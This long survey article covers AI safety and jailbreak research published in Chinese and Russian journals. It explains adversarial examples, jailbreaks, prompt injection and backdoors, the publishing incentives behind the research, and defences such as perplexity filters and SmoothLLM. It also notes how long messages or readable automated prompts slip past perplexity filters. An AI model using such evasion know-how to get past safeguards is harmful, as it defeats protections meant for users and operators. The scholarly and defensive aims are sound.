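# AI safety and jailbreak research in Chinese and Russian national journals and institutes

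## The research and the publishing systems in outline

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. A large part of the field deals with deliberate attacks, in which people give a model inputs designed to make it fail or produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and with defences against them. Universities and state institutes in China and Russia also do this work. They publish some of it in English and the rest in national journals, which come out in China or Russia, mainly in the national language and for readers there, so someone who reads only English may never come across it.

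### Attacks and defences

The oldest idea in this literature is the adversarial example: an input that someone has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who worked with images. To a computer a picture is a long list of numbers, x, which record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Let f be the model and y the correct label, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is then a second picture x′ with

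$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y.$$

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the limit on that size. The choice of p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two pictures, which leaves room to change a few pixels a lot. A targeted attack is stricter because f(x′) must equal one particular wrong label.

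The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of at most 0.007 to each pixel value, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, it labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda. The example appears in the opening lines of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) and in a Russian lecture by Chistyakova (Чистякова, 2025), *Атаки на модели машинного обучения и методы защиты* ("Attacks on machine learning models and methods of defence"), for a course at the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

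Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than an adversarial δ does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a short piece of algebra. Suppose a model multiplies each of the n values in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. The altered picture then scores

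$$w^\top x' = w^\top x + w^\top \delta.$$

If δ moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With made-up but plausible numbers of 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, although no value moves by more than 0.007. The combined effect grows as pictures get bigger, even though the limit on each change stays the same. This is exact for a purely linear model. Applying it to deep networks relies on the hypothesis that they behave in a nearly linear way, and other researchers have since proposed other explanations.

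Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another, even one trained on different data. An attacker therefore does not need access to the target model's internal parameters. Papers in all three languages distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has those parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

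Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working on inputs altered to fool it. Chistyakova sorts the defences into three families and notes the drawbacks of each. A detector can try to spot altered inputs, but attackers can fool the detector as well. Filtering or compressing a picture can destroy the alteration, but it degrades the picture, and an attacker who knows about the filter can work around it. Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data, which takes a lot of computing and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Early results for adversarial training were encouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In their first trial, the error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the loss of accuracy is common but not inevitable. The classifier's average confidence in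 its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

Language models brought further terms, including alignment, which is training and design meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. For a chatbot, that includes learning to refuse some requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) instead defines alignment as a model's tendency to act as intended, where the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

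A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. It is similar to an adversarial example, but has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how far an adversarial example may differ from the original input. A jailbreak can be long and strange, and need not resemble any harmless text. This makes robustness harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, because there is no agreed neighbourhood of inputs within which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

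Prompt injection exploits applications that combine their own instructions with outside text and send both to a language model. The attacker puts instructions into the outside text. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the injection direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in a source that the system consults, such as a web page. To create a backdoor, an attacker tampers with the model's training so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

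Red-teaming means attacking a model to find and repair its weaknesses. Much of what looks like attack research is this kind of testing, and Chistyakova tells students that an adversarial attack is also a tool for checking a model. Testing can make attacks harder, but it cannot rule them out. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model retains any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out.

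### One word for safety and security

Chinese 安全 (*anquan*) and Russian безопасность (*bezopasnost*) each mean both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers keep apart, at least in principle. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's school of cybersecurity, borrows the distinction that safety is about the system harming its surroundings and security is about something in the surroundings harming the system. A worn-out brake is a safety problem, a stolen password is a security problem, and a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes is both.

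Jailbreaks could count as a security problem, because there is an attacker, or as a safety problem, because the harm comes from the model's output. Bengio and colleagues include protection against malicious misuse in safety and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of the code. Zhao's table lists misusers and adversarial examples among the sources of security risk. Specialists therefore disagree about where the work belongs even when they have two words for it, and according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), writers in English often use the terms interchangeably. Chinese and Russian authors do not have to choose between the terms as English authors do, so whoever translates the title makes the choice.

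The Chinese word, *anquan*, is broader still. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that it covers extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models, and "content security", which includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. Some translators write "safety/security" rather than choose between the two.

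The English word chosen for *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, affects which documents a title search finds. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published part of a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI *anquan* as an "AI Security White Paper". The section on what *anquan* means for AI, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. These are standard references in writing on AI safety, but a search of English titles for "AI safety" would miss the document.

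*Survey of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a Chinese survey in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, covers four families of attack: prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks and backdoors. It deals with attackers who steer models into unethical or false output, which many English-speaking researchers would readily call a safety topic. But the journal's own English abstract translates 安全 as "security" and never uses the word "safety", so a search for "AI safety" will miss the survey, although a search for "jailbreak" will find it.

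The Russian example is Garbuk's *Задачи информационной безопасности систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Information security tasks for artificial intelligence systems"), which the catalogue of Moscow's Higher School of Economics lists under the subject heading "Information security. Protection of information". The article covers the theft or corruption of data, but also the risk that a machine learning system stops doing its job properly. A reader browsing for work on AI reliability has no reason to look under that heading.

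Searching in Chinese has the opposite problem of returning too many papers. The phrase 人工智能安全 can mean AI safety or AI security, so the results mix papers on hacking and content control with those on dangerous model behaviour. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*, a word now used for guarding and public protection) for security, while laws and standards would keep their official names. Zhao concedes that settled usage is the strongest objection, and gives examples but no count of the papers searchers miss, so the size of the loss is unknown. For now, the names of techniques make better search terms than the name of the field, because 越狱 (jailbreak), 对抗样本 (adversarial example) and состязательная атака (adversarial attack) are much narrower than the Chinese or Russian word for safety. In Russian it also helps to try доверенный ИИ ("trusted AI"), the name of a national research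 programme on AI whose security and reliability people can check.

### Two streams of papers

The English-language research appears at international conferences and on arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before or without formal publication. In 2023 Sun, Zhang, Deng, Cheng and Huang posted a framework there for assessing the safety of Chinese language models, covering eight kinds of safety scenario and six kinds of instruction attack. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published frameworks for classifying AI risks, added it and featured it in *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026). Sheehan surveyed papers of this kind in 2024 and found that most came from research groups at leading Chinese universities and relatively few from Chinese AI companies.

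The survey in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* belongs to the national stream. It covers a related topic and is written in Chinese, with an English title and abstract. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can learn from these which four families of attack it covers, but not its assessment of the defences. Chinese journals often provide an English title and abstract, which are enough for an index to list a paper and for such a reader to guess at its contents.

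The same person can write for both streams, and occasionally a single paper is meant for both. Zhao's article on *anquan* is on arXiv in Chinese, followed by a complete English version that, according to a note, is for the site's moderators, indexing and readers abroad. Ideas clearly enter both countries from abroad. The research papers named on Chistyakova's slides, beginning with Szegedy and Goodfellow, are all in English, so a Russian student meets the international literature in the first lecture on the subject. It is much less certain that Chinese and Russian ideas reach researchers abroad to a comparable extent.

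For Chinese science as a whole, the national stream is larger. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) quotes statistics for 2023 from the China Association for Science and Technology. Chinese-language science journals published about 997,300 citable articles in the natural sciences that year, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals of the Science Citation Index, a commercial index of selected journals worldwide, mostly in English. That is nearly 1.4 domestic articles for every one in the index.

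The comparison is rough because it covers every natural science and leaves out conference papers and preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their English work. For AI safety alone, the balance could easily be reversed. The figures do show that Chinese scientists commonly publish at home in Chinese, which is not by itself a sign that a paper was rejected somewhere better.

Ownership of China's domestic journals is also very scattered. By the same statistics, the country has 5,211 scientific journals under 3,217 owners, and about three quarters of those owners have just one journal. Because no small group of big publishers could supply the whole literature in a standard form, readers depend on databases that collect it.

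### The databases

Five of them matter for following this work.

- CNKI, short for China National Knowledge Infrastructure, is one of the two large databases of Chinese journal articles that matter here, and it also has an English-language site.
- Wanfang Data is the other, run by a company that dates from 1993 and has the backing of an information institute under China's science ministry.
- eLibrary is Russia's main online library of scholarly articles and the home of the Russian Science Citation Index (РИНЦ in Russian), which records the citations between them.
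- Math-Net.Ru, a portal of the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow, carries Russian journals in mathematics and neighbouring fields, including parts of computer science.
- OpenAlex is a free worldwide index of scholarly work that opened in 2022 on the foundations of an earlier Microsoft index. Researchers use it widely to count and compare countries' output.

Unlike the other four, OpenAlex holds descriptions of papers, many of them gathered from other collections. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of its data on Chinese journals comes from domestic platforms such as CNKI. OpenAlex covers only 37% of the Chinese core journals they checked, so a Chinese article can be available in full on Wanfang but missing from the index that a foreign analyst uses to measure Chinese research.

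## Why researchers publish in national journals

Researchers have to show their publications to bodies such as universities deciding on promotions, ministries that funded their projects, and councils that award degrees. In China and Russia, these bodies often rely on lists of approved journals, so a researcher may choose a journal from a list before writing the paper. The lists cover every science, and a paper on jailbreaks counts towards a promotion or a degree in much the same way as a paper in any other field.

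### The Chinese lists

Zhang and colleagues count seven prominent journal lists in China. One of the oldest is the Peking University core list, formally *A Guide to the Core Journals of China*. The university's library started it in 1992 and since 2008 has revised it every three years with the help of a dozen other university libraries. Only Chinese-language journals from mainland China are eligible. The 2023 edition includes 1,987 journals, 446 of them in industrial technology, the class where Chinese libraries put computing. Journals on lists of this kind are called core journals.

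The National Science Library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences produces the Chinese Science Citation Database. The database is both a list of journals the library selects and an index of which articles cite which.

Computer scientists also have their own journal list. The China Computer Federation (CCF), their professional society, grades Chinese journals by letter, and the journals advertise their grades. The *Journal of Computer Research and Development* shows a "class A" label on the web page of *Jailbreak Attack for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Ding and colleagues (2024). Four of the five authors were master's students, the fifth was an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and two state research programmes funded the work. Such a label probably matters most to the students, because a committee that has never heard of them can still judge the paper's standing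 at a glance. The usual complaint about journal lists is that they let committees judge a paper without reading it.

### The rules of February 2020

For years, Chinese scientists had stronger incentives to publish in journals in the Science Citation Index (SCI). In *关于规范高等学校SCI论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见* ("Opinions on regulating the use of SCI paper indicators in universities"), China's education and science ministries (2020) complained that SCI figures had become core indicators in promotions, funding and university rankings, and that some researchers now treated them as the goal of research. The ministries told universities to stop using the figures as a direct basis for judging people, to end bonuses tied directly to them, and not to give departments SCI quotas or require SCI papers for graduation.

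That weakens one reason to publish abroad. A reason to publish at home came from a separate document dated one day earlier, 17 February 2020. In *关于破除科技评价中"唯论文"不良导向的若干措施（试行）* ("Measures against the 'papers only' tendency in research evaluation"), the Ministry of Science and Technology told evaluators of basic research to look at a small number of "representative works" instead of a full list of papers. At least a third of these should "in principle" come from domestic journals. The ministry capped representative works at five for a basic research project, so a researcher who submits five needs two from domestic journals. A national laboratory may submit up to 20 per evaluation period, and one that submits 20 needs seven.

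A domestic journal in this sense is one that comes out in China, whatever language it uses. The same measures encourage new English-language journals in China and better English abstracts in the Chinese ones, so an author can meet the quota without writing a paper in Chinese. Nor did the ministry devalue the best foreign venues. It named three kinds of "high-quality" paper:

- papers in Chinese journals with international influence,
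- papers in leading international journals,
- papers presented at top conferences in China or abroad.

Each institution's academic committee decides which venues qualify. The international conferences that matter so much in AI therefore kept their value.

The rules on publication fees may matter more than the quota. Researchers with national project grants can charge these fees to the grant only for representative works and the three kinds of high-quality paper, and any fee above 20,000 yuan needs the committee's approval first. They can still use grant money to publish in a top journal, but must find other money for an expensive foreign journal of middling reputation. If the rules lead researchers to publish more in national journals, the papers most likely to shift are those that used to go to mid-tier foreign journals, not the strongest work.

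For applied research, the ministry told evaluators not to use papers as the main measure, but to judge new techniques, products, software and standards. Managers of applied projects may not even require applicants to report their papers. An engineer who builds a filter against harmful output therefore needs a prestigious publication less than a theorist does, but may still want to record the work in a short article in Chinese.

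The measures also direct universities to strictly vet any paper that might touch on national security or state secrets, which could plausibly include research on attacking AI systems. The rule applies equally to papers for Chinese journals and foreign conferences.

### How far China has applied them

Local governments copied the policy quickly. Fujian province's science department issued its own version in April 2020. A plan on the website of Xinyang, a city in Henan province, repeated the one-third rule in 2021.

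The old measures proved hard to replace. Chen Yunwei and Zhang Zhiqiang predicted this on a Chinese Academy of Sciences website in September 2020, since a committee that stops counting papers needs another basis for its decisions. Two years later, eight ministries and state bodies, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, conceded that the new standards were not properly in place. They launched pilot schemes with six provincial and city governments, including those of Shanghai and Shenzhen, and with selected institutions.

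Chinese researchers still publish in foreign journals. In 2023, three years after the reform, they published a large number of papers in SCI journals, although we can't tell from a single year's total whether the share going to domestic journals rose. The reform gives Chinese authors a reason to publish some of their work in domestic journals, but it doesn't force them to publish their best papers there.

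### Russian degrees and the VAK list

In Russia, the academic degree is the strongest link between researchers and national journals. The Higher Attestation Commission (VAK in Russian), which oversees degrees, keeps a list of peer-reviewed journals where candidates should publish the main results of their theses. I. E. Ilyina and co-authors described the list in 2025 as a tool for training highly qualified staff, according to *Review of the Information and Analytical Publication* (2026).

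Russia has two research degrees, the candidate of sciences, which is roughly a PhD, and the higher doctor of sciences. The government's 2013 regulation on degrees required candidates in technical fields to publish at least two articles in approved journals, and doctors at least ten. A registration certificate for a computer program counts as an article. The Higher Attestation Commission also sorts journals into categories, with K1 at the top.

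*The international component of the Unified State Register of Scholarly Publication Channels* (Kosyakov and Kochetkov, 2026) reports that the list had 3,199 titles at the end of 2024 and that some of those journals showed signs of weak or absent peer review. A journal's place on the list therefore shows that its articles can count towards a degree, but it is only weak evidence that a referee read them closely.

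### The break of 2022

Until 2022, another set of rules encouraged Russian researchers to publish abroad. The state pays institutes for basic research and checks their output partly by counting publications. For a long time it counted papers in journals indexed by two commercial citation databases, Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus. In March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government suspended its requirements and targets for such papers, at first until the end of the year. Russian organisations' access to both databases was restricted that year. Clarivate also stopped considering applications from Russian journals, though Kosyakov and Kochetkov note that Scopus still accepts them.

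The state's replacement was the "White List", which officials began compiling in 2022. It has about 30,000 Russian and foreign journals, according to the library of Novosibirsk State Technical University, and the state recommends it for assessing both institutions and individual researchers. The compilers mostly merged the journals in Web of Science, those in Scopus, and RSCI, a selection of leading Russian titles. They later removed 16 journals on LGBT themes and 480 of Elsevier's open-access journals, the latter for "unfriendly actions of a political nature". A government resolution of November 2024 provides for replacing references to journals in Web of Science and Scopus with "White List journals" throughout Russian regulations.

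Russian authors still get credit for publishing in English abroad, because the White List includes most of the journals from the two Western databases, but they no longer have to do so. The business newspaper *Vedomosti* (September 2026) described the effect on Russian papers in international journals as a marked shift towards the East and the global South, with publication in the West continuing at a lower level.

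A single state register, the ЕГПНИ, is now replacing the White List. Officials published its Russian half in September 2025 by merging the Russian part of the White List with the VAK list, so one register now covers both degrees and research assessment. The foreign half was still a draft in mid-2026, when the Russian Academy of Sciences sent it to its divisions for review. The draft covered 28,943 foreign journals and recommended 16,911 (58%). The White List remained in everyday use. In May 2026, for example, an archaeology institute was still using its levels to sort the field's main journals.

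Kosyakov and Kochetkov object that the draft adds together largely unrelated measures, such as how often other papers cite a journal, how complete its online records are, and which countries its authors come from. Political grounds can also lower a journal's level. A low level might then mean poor science or only an incomplete database entry. Both work for eLibrary, which runs its own citation index and so has a stake in how the state measures research. Their complaint is still easy to check, because the criteria are in the draft and they posted their data. If the state adopts the draft unchanged, Russian authors will find it harder to tell which foreign journals are safe to choose, and a Russian journal with a settled status will look more attractive.

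Some universities also steer their staff toward domestic journals. In May 2026, the rector of Moscow State University of Psychology and Education issued a list of recommended domestic journals that covers informatics among other subjects.

### One researcher's publications

Narek Maloyan's candidate thesis at Moscow State University is about attacks on large language models and defences against them. Its summary, *Разработка методов оценки и повышения устойчивости больших языковых моделей к вариациям входных последовательностей* (2026) ("Development of methods for assessing and improving the robustness of large language models to variations in input sequences"), lists nine publications. The thesis defence is set for 17 September 2026.

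| Publications | Where | Language of title | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 articles | *International Journal of Open Information Technologies* | English | VAK list, K1 |
| 1 article | *Современные информационные технологии и ИТ-образование* ("Modern Information Technologies and IT Education") | English | VAK list, K2 |
| 2 software certificates | Russian state registration | Russian | Equivalent to VAK articles |
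| 1 conference paper | DCCN, a Moscow conference whose proceedings Springer publishes | English | Indexed in Scopus |
| 1 conference paper | DIALOG, a Moscow conference on computational linguistics | English | Outside the VAK count |
| 1 preprint | arXiv | English | Outside the VAK count |

Six of the nine publications count as VAK publications or equivalents, while the 2013 regulation requires at least two. All six date from 2025 or 2026, shortly before the defence. This is consistent with the degree rules influencing the choice of journal, although people finishing a thesis tend to publish a lot anyway. The Springer paper, the easiest of the nine to find from abroad, is not among the six.

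Surprisingly, all seven of this author's papers are almost certainly in English, including the four in Russian journals. Their titles are in English, while the same bibliography lists the certificates in Russian. The thesis is in Russian, so a reader without Russian could follow most of the research through the individual papers but could not read the text that connects them.

Researchers also publish some new results in national journals rather than saving them all for foreign venues. Maloyan presents an algorithm for testing language models that act as judges as one of the thesis's original contributions, and the article describing it is in a Russian K1 journal. A preprint on attacks against such judges went on arXiv the same year. One thesis cannot show what is typical of Russian researchers, but it shows that a student can satisfy the degree rules and also write for foreign readers.

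### What the incentives predict

If researchers follow these incentives, national journals and English-language venues should publish different kinds of papers. Surveys should be common in Chinese journals, because a survey gives students a recognised publication and is useful to readers who prefer Chinese, while the big AI conferences mainly accept new results. Applied engineering papers should also appear in Chinese journals, since Chinese evaluators put less weight on where such work is published. Russian national journals should publish many articles by people working towards a degree. The most original results should appear in English, because top conference papers still count in China and foreign journal articles still count in Russia.

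This is a prediction based on the rules, and only checking the papers can confirm it. A series of original experiments published in Chinese-language core journals, with no English version, would be strong evidence against it. For Russia, language and place of publication have to be considered separately, because Maloyan's new algorithm was published in English in a Russian journal.

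## What Chinese-language journals publish on jailbreaks and robustness

Chinese journals publish both surveys and original experiments, including tests on Chinese text, even though researchers have an incentive to publish their best experiments abroad in English. Between May 2024 and early 2026, the journals published at least nine surveys that cover jailbreaks, several of which overlap.

### The special topic of May 2024

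In May 2024 the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* published a collection of papers on large models and security. Its introduction, *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024) ("Large models, both good and evil"), describes 12 papers, eight of which present a new method, dataset or test. The other four are a survey of jailbreaks, a Tsinghua University essay on the social effects of language models, the Beijing company Zhipu's account of its own safety work, and a Guangzhou University survey of deceptive defences for computer networks that includes a small experiment.

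Only three of the eight original papers test how language models behave. Zhang Mi's team at Fudan University built JADE-DB, a test set based on human-written questions. Software rewrites each question to make it more likely to expose a failure, while keeping its meaning and natural wording. Another Fudan team measured how well GPT models perform ordinary language tasks when the text is altered. Researchers at Zhejiang University tested how editing a model's stored knowledge affects its refusal of harmful requests. The other five papers cover backdoors in image classifiers, moral judgement of text, offensive memes, fake news, and a faster way to run a model without revealing private data. The Chinese term 安全 is broad enough to include all these topics, though few people would call them all AI safety in English.

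Original work in a Chinese journal has sometimes appeared elsewhere first. The JADE team, for example, posted an English paper on its method in 2023, which the collection's introduction cites. The figure of eight out of 12 is also not a reliable estimate for Chinese journals generally, because the editors had room for only a few submissions and chose partly for a spread of topics.

The editorial introduction criticizes automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes test questions for another. These systems reuse the questions that worked, so their tests drift towards a single type. Most stop after one exchange and miss failures that take several. The classifier that judges the answers also produces both false positives and false negatives, so a low failure rate may only reflect its errors.

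### How the surveys explain jailbreaks

The jailbreak survey in that collection, by Li Nan and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, sorts attacks by whether a person writes the prompt, a language model generates it, or an optimisation algorithm searches for it. It divides defences into internal ones, which change the model itself, and external ones, which put filters and other checks around it. The collection's introduction adds a fourth family of attack, in which the attacker tampers with the model's internal values. That addition matters for open-weight models, because an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave out any external filter.

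*A Review of Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Liang, He, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a second survey, appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Security* in September 2024. One of its six authors, Liu Aishan, is at Beihang University in Beijing. The survey criticises earlier reviews for describing attacks one by one and neglecting how they relate to each other. It arranges defences by stage, from training to deployment, and discusses how to measure whether a defence works. That discussion is useful because defences tested on different prompts, models and judges are hard to compare.

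*Survey of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, published by Tai Jianwei and five co-authors in March 2025, treats jailbreaks as one of four kinds of attack and describes the mechanism, effects and potential risks of each. Its broader scope is more useful to someone securing a whole application, where a malicious web page may be a bigger threat than a malicious user.

In June 2025, Li Xitao, Wu, Zheng and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University published a survey, *大语言模型越狱攻击* ("Jailbreak attacks on large language models"), in *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. It defines a jailbreak by its method, object and target, and traces the root cause to a mismatch between the model's role as a service, which is to do what the customer asks, and its values, which sometimes require it to refuse.

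That explanation is close to one that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt at Berkeley gave in English in 2023, which the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* had already reported in Chinese. They described two weaknesses. Training to be helpful competes with training to refuse, and a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. The Xi'an survey seems to restate the first weakness in broader terms. Its more distinctive contribution is a history that treats attacks and defences as a game in which each side's moves change the other's options.

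*Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the longest of the surveys, at 40 pages. Its authors come from Zhejiang, Guizhou, Fuzhou, Xi'an Jiaotong and Beijing Jiaotong universities and the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Because 安全 can mean either "security" or "safety", they print the intended English word next to it, and they distinguish the two much as Zhao does. They count wasted energy as harm that the model does to its surroundings, so they classify an attack that makes a model use extra computing power as a safety problem.

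Jiang and colleagues also extend the definition of an adversarial example from classifiers to chatbots. Let M be the model, and let E be a function that gives 1 if an output meets human expectations and 0 if it doesn't. An altered input x + δ is adversarial if

$$M(x+\delta) \ne y \ \text{ for a classifier}, \qquad E(M(x+\delta)) = 0 \ \text{ for a text generator},$$

with ‖δ‖ below a small limit ε in both cases. Replacing the correct label y with E is sensible, because a chatbot's answer has no single correct label. Keeping ε is harder to justify, because the survey goes on to treat jailbreaks as adversarial examples, and jailbreaks have no such limit. The formula suits misspellings and synonyms much better than it suits the attacks that worry chatbot operators most.

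*Recent progress of the security research for multimodal large models* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Image and Graphics* in June, surveys security research on models that take in pictures and sound as well as text. Its authors work at eight institutions, including Beihang, the University of Science and Technology of China and Shenzhen MSU-BIT University, a joint venture with Moscow State University. The survey lists seven risks: adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, backdoors, copyright theft, hallucination, poor performance on unfamiliar data, and bias.

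Each added type of input gives an attacker another way to attack a model. One cited study tested GPT-4o with text, images and audio, and found that audio increased the risk. Another found that altered images do the most damage when a model has to classify or caption them. The alterations do less damage when a user asks about another part of the image, probably because the question gives the model reliable information that the attacker hasn't changed.

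In November 2025, Ren, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) of Zhejiang University wrote a seven-page overview, *Jailbreak Attack and Defense of Large Language Models*, for the *Computing Magazine of the CCF*. According to its Chinese abstract, jailbreaks matter because they lead a model to produce biased or violent content and so put the company that runs it in breach of safety regulations. The English abstract also lists malicious exploitation as a consequence. A Chinese company therefore has a legal reason to care about jailbreaks even when nobody acts on the output.

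More surveys appeared in 2026. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) of Inner Mongolia University of Technology published another general one, *Overview of Security Research on Jailbreak Attacks Against Generative Large Models*. Tao, Huang and colleagues (2026), from the army's engineering university and Sichuan University, covered a narrower subject in *A review of black-box jailbreak attacks on large language models for optimization*. Narrow surveys are probably more useful by now, because Chinese readers already have many general ones.

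### Three defences in detail

Guo and colleagues explain several defences fully enough to show why each one works against some attacks and fails against others.

The simplest is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability P based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

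$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Prompts generated by an optimisation algorithm often end in gibberish, which has a far higher perplexity than normal writing.

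A long message can hide the gibberish, however. Twenty garbled tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000, raise a message's perplexity from 20 to about 126 if they follow 40 ordinary tokens, but only to about 26 if they follow 400. A fixed threshold would catch the short message and miss the long one. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length for their 2023 filter, which Guo and colleagues describe. A later method scores each token separately instead of averaging over the whole message.

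No version of this filter does much to stop a jailbreak that a person wrote in fluent prose. Jiang and colleagues also report on automated attacks that keep their prompts readable to get past such filters.

Another defence, SmoothLLM by Robey and colleagues, relies on the fragility of many machine-made attacks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes each one at random, and goes with the majority result. Suppose each change has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, independently of the others. With five copies, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting therefore helps only when each change breaks the attack more than half the time. SmoothLLM also multiplies the computation by the number of copies.

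SmoothLLM changes characters in the prompt at random. In their Chinese survey, Guo and colleagues say that it also paraphrases, condenses and expands the prompt, but those steps belong to a separate defence, SemanticSmooth. Random typos rarely disturb a fluent jailbreak, while a paraphrase might, so a reader who relied on the survey alone would expect too much of SmoothLLM.

Pictures need a different approach. Many multimodal models use a ready-made component called an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that the language model can work with. CLIP is a popular one. An attacker can alter a picture so that the encoder produces misleading numbers, and the attack then works on many models that share the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIP to resist this. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the training looks for

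$$\min_{\varphi} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x)\|^2,$$

averaged over many pictures x. The inner step finds the small change δ that pushes the new encoder's output furthest from the original. The outer step adjusts the new encoder to bring the two back together.

This method needs no labels, and a developer can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. An earlier attempt by Mao and colleagues used labelled pictures from ImageNet and made CLIP noticeably worse at tasks outside that dataset. The newer method largely avoids this problem, but it still makes CLIP somewhat worse at capturing what a picture means, and other researchers have since tried to correct that.

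Guo and colleagues conclude that checks on inputs and outputs are flexible and quick to install but may fail against complicated attacks, while retraining gives stronger long-term protection but costs more. That seems fair, although an operator can use both.

### Experiments on Chinese and English text

The *Journal of Software* published one of the clearest examples of research suited to a Chinese-language journal. In *中文对抗攻击下的 ChatGPT 鲁棒性评估* ("Evaluating ChatGPT's robustness under Chinese adversarial attacks"), Zhang Yunting and colleagues (2025) attacked ChatGPT with nine existing methods for altering Chinese text. All nine find and change the words that most affect a model's decision. ChatGPT had to classify Chinese news and judge whether Chinese reviews were positive or negative. In the article's illustration, a model classifies a positive review as negative after a longer phrase meaning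 "cheap" is replaced with a two-character synonym.

The team turned the attack success rates into a robustness score, on which ChatGPT scored nearly 20% higher than a Chinese version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Even so, the most effective attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it applies only to sorting texts into categories, a small part of what people use chatbots for. They also devised an automatic score for how fluent an altered text is, to replace human raters. An altered text is a fair test only if people can still read it easily, so automating this check saves researchers real effort.

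*A Trusted Evaluation System for Safe Deployment of Large Language Models* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment at Zhejiang University. The researchers collected 39,253 questions from 12 public datasets, mostly on logic, mathematics and common sense, and made them multiple-choice so that software could mark the answers. They then altered the text to imitate everyday errors, such as typos, speech-recognition mistakes and letters misread by a scanner. They sent more than a million queries to ChatGPT, LLaMA and OPT. ChatGPT's results were as follows.

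| Change to the text | Wrong answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | – |
| Characters inserted | 41.6% | 27.5% |
| Characters repeated | 44.6% | 30.5% |
| Characters deleted | 51.9% | 38.6% |
| Words inserted | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Words replaced | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| Words deleted | 61.9% | 49.8% |
| Look-alike letters, lightest setting | 42.5% | 28.2% |
| Look-alike letters, heaviest setting | 55.9% | 41.9% |

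Missing words did far more harm than stray characters, as one would expect with a human reader too. The effect differed greatly between datasets. Removing words from algebra problems raised ChatGPT's error rate from 48% to 90%. On a set of true-or-false statements about common knowledge, the error rate started at 34%, and no kind of damage raised it above 40%.

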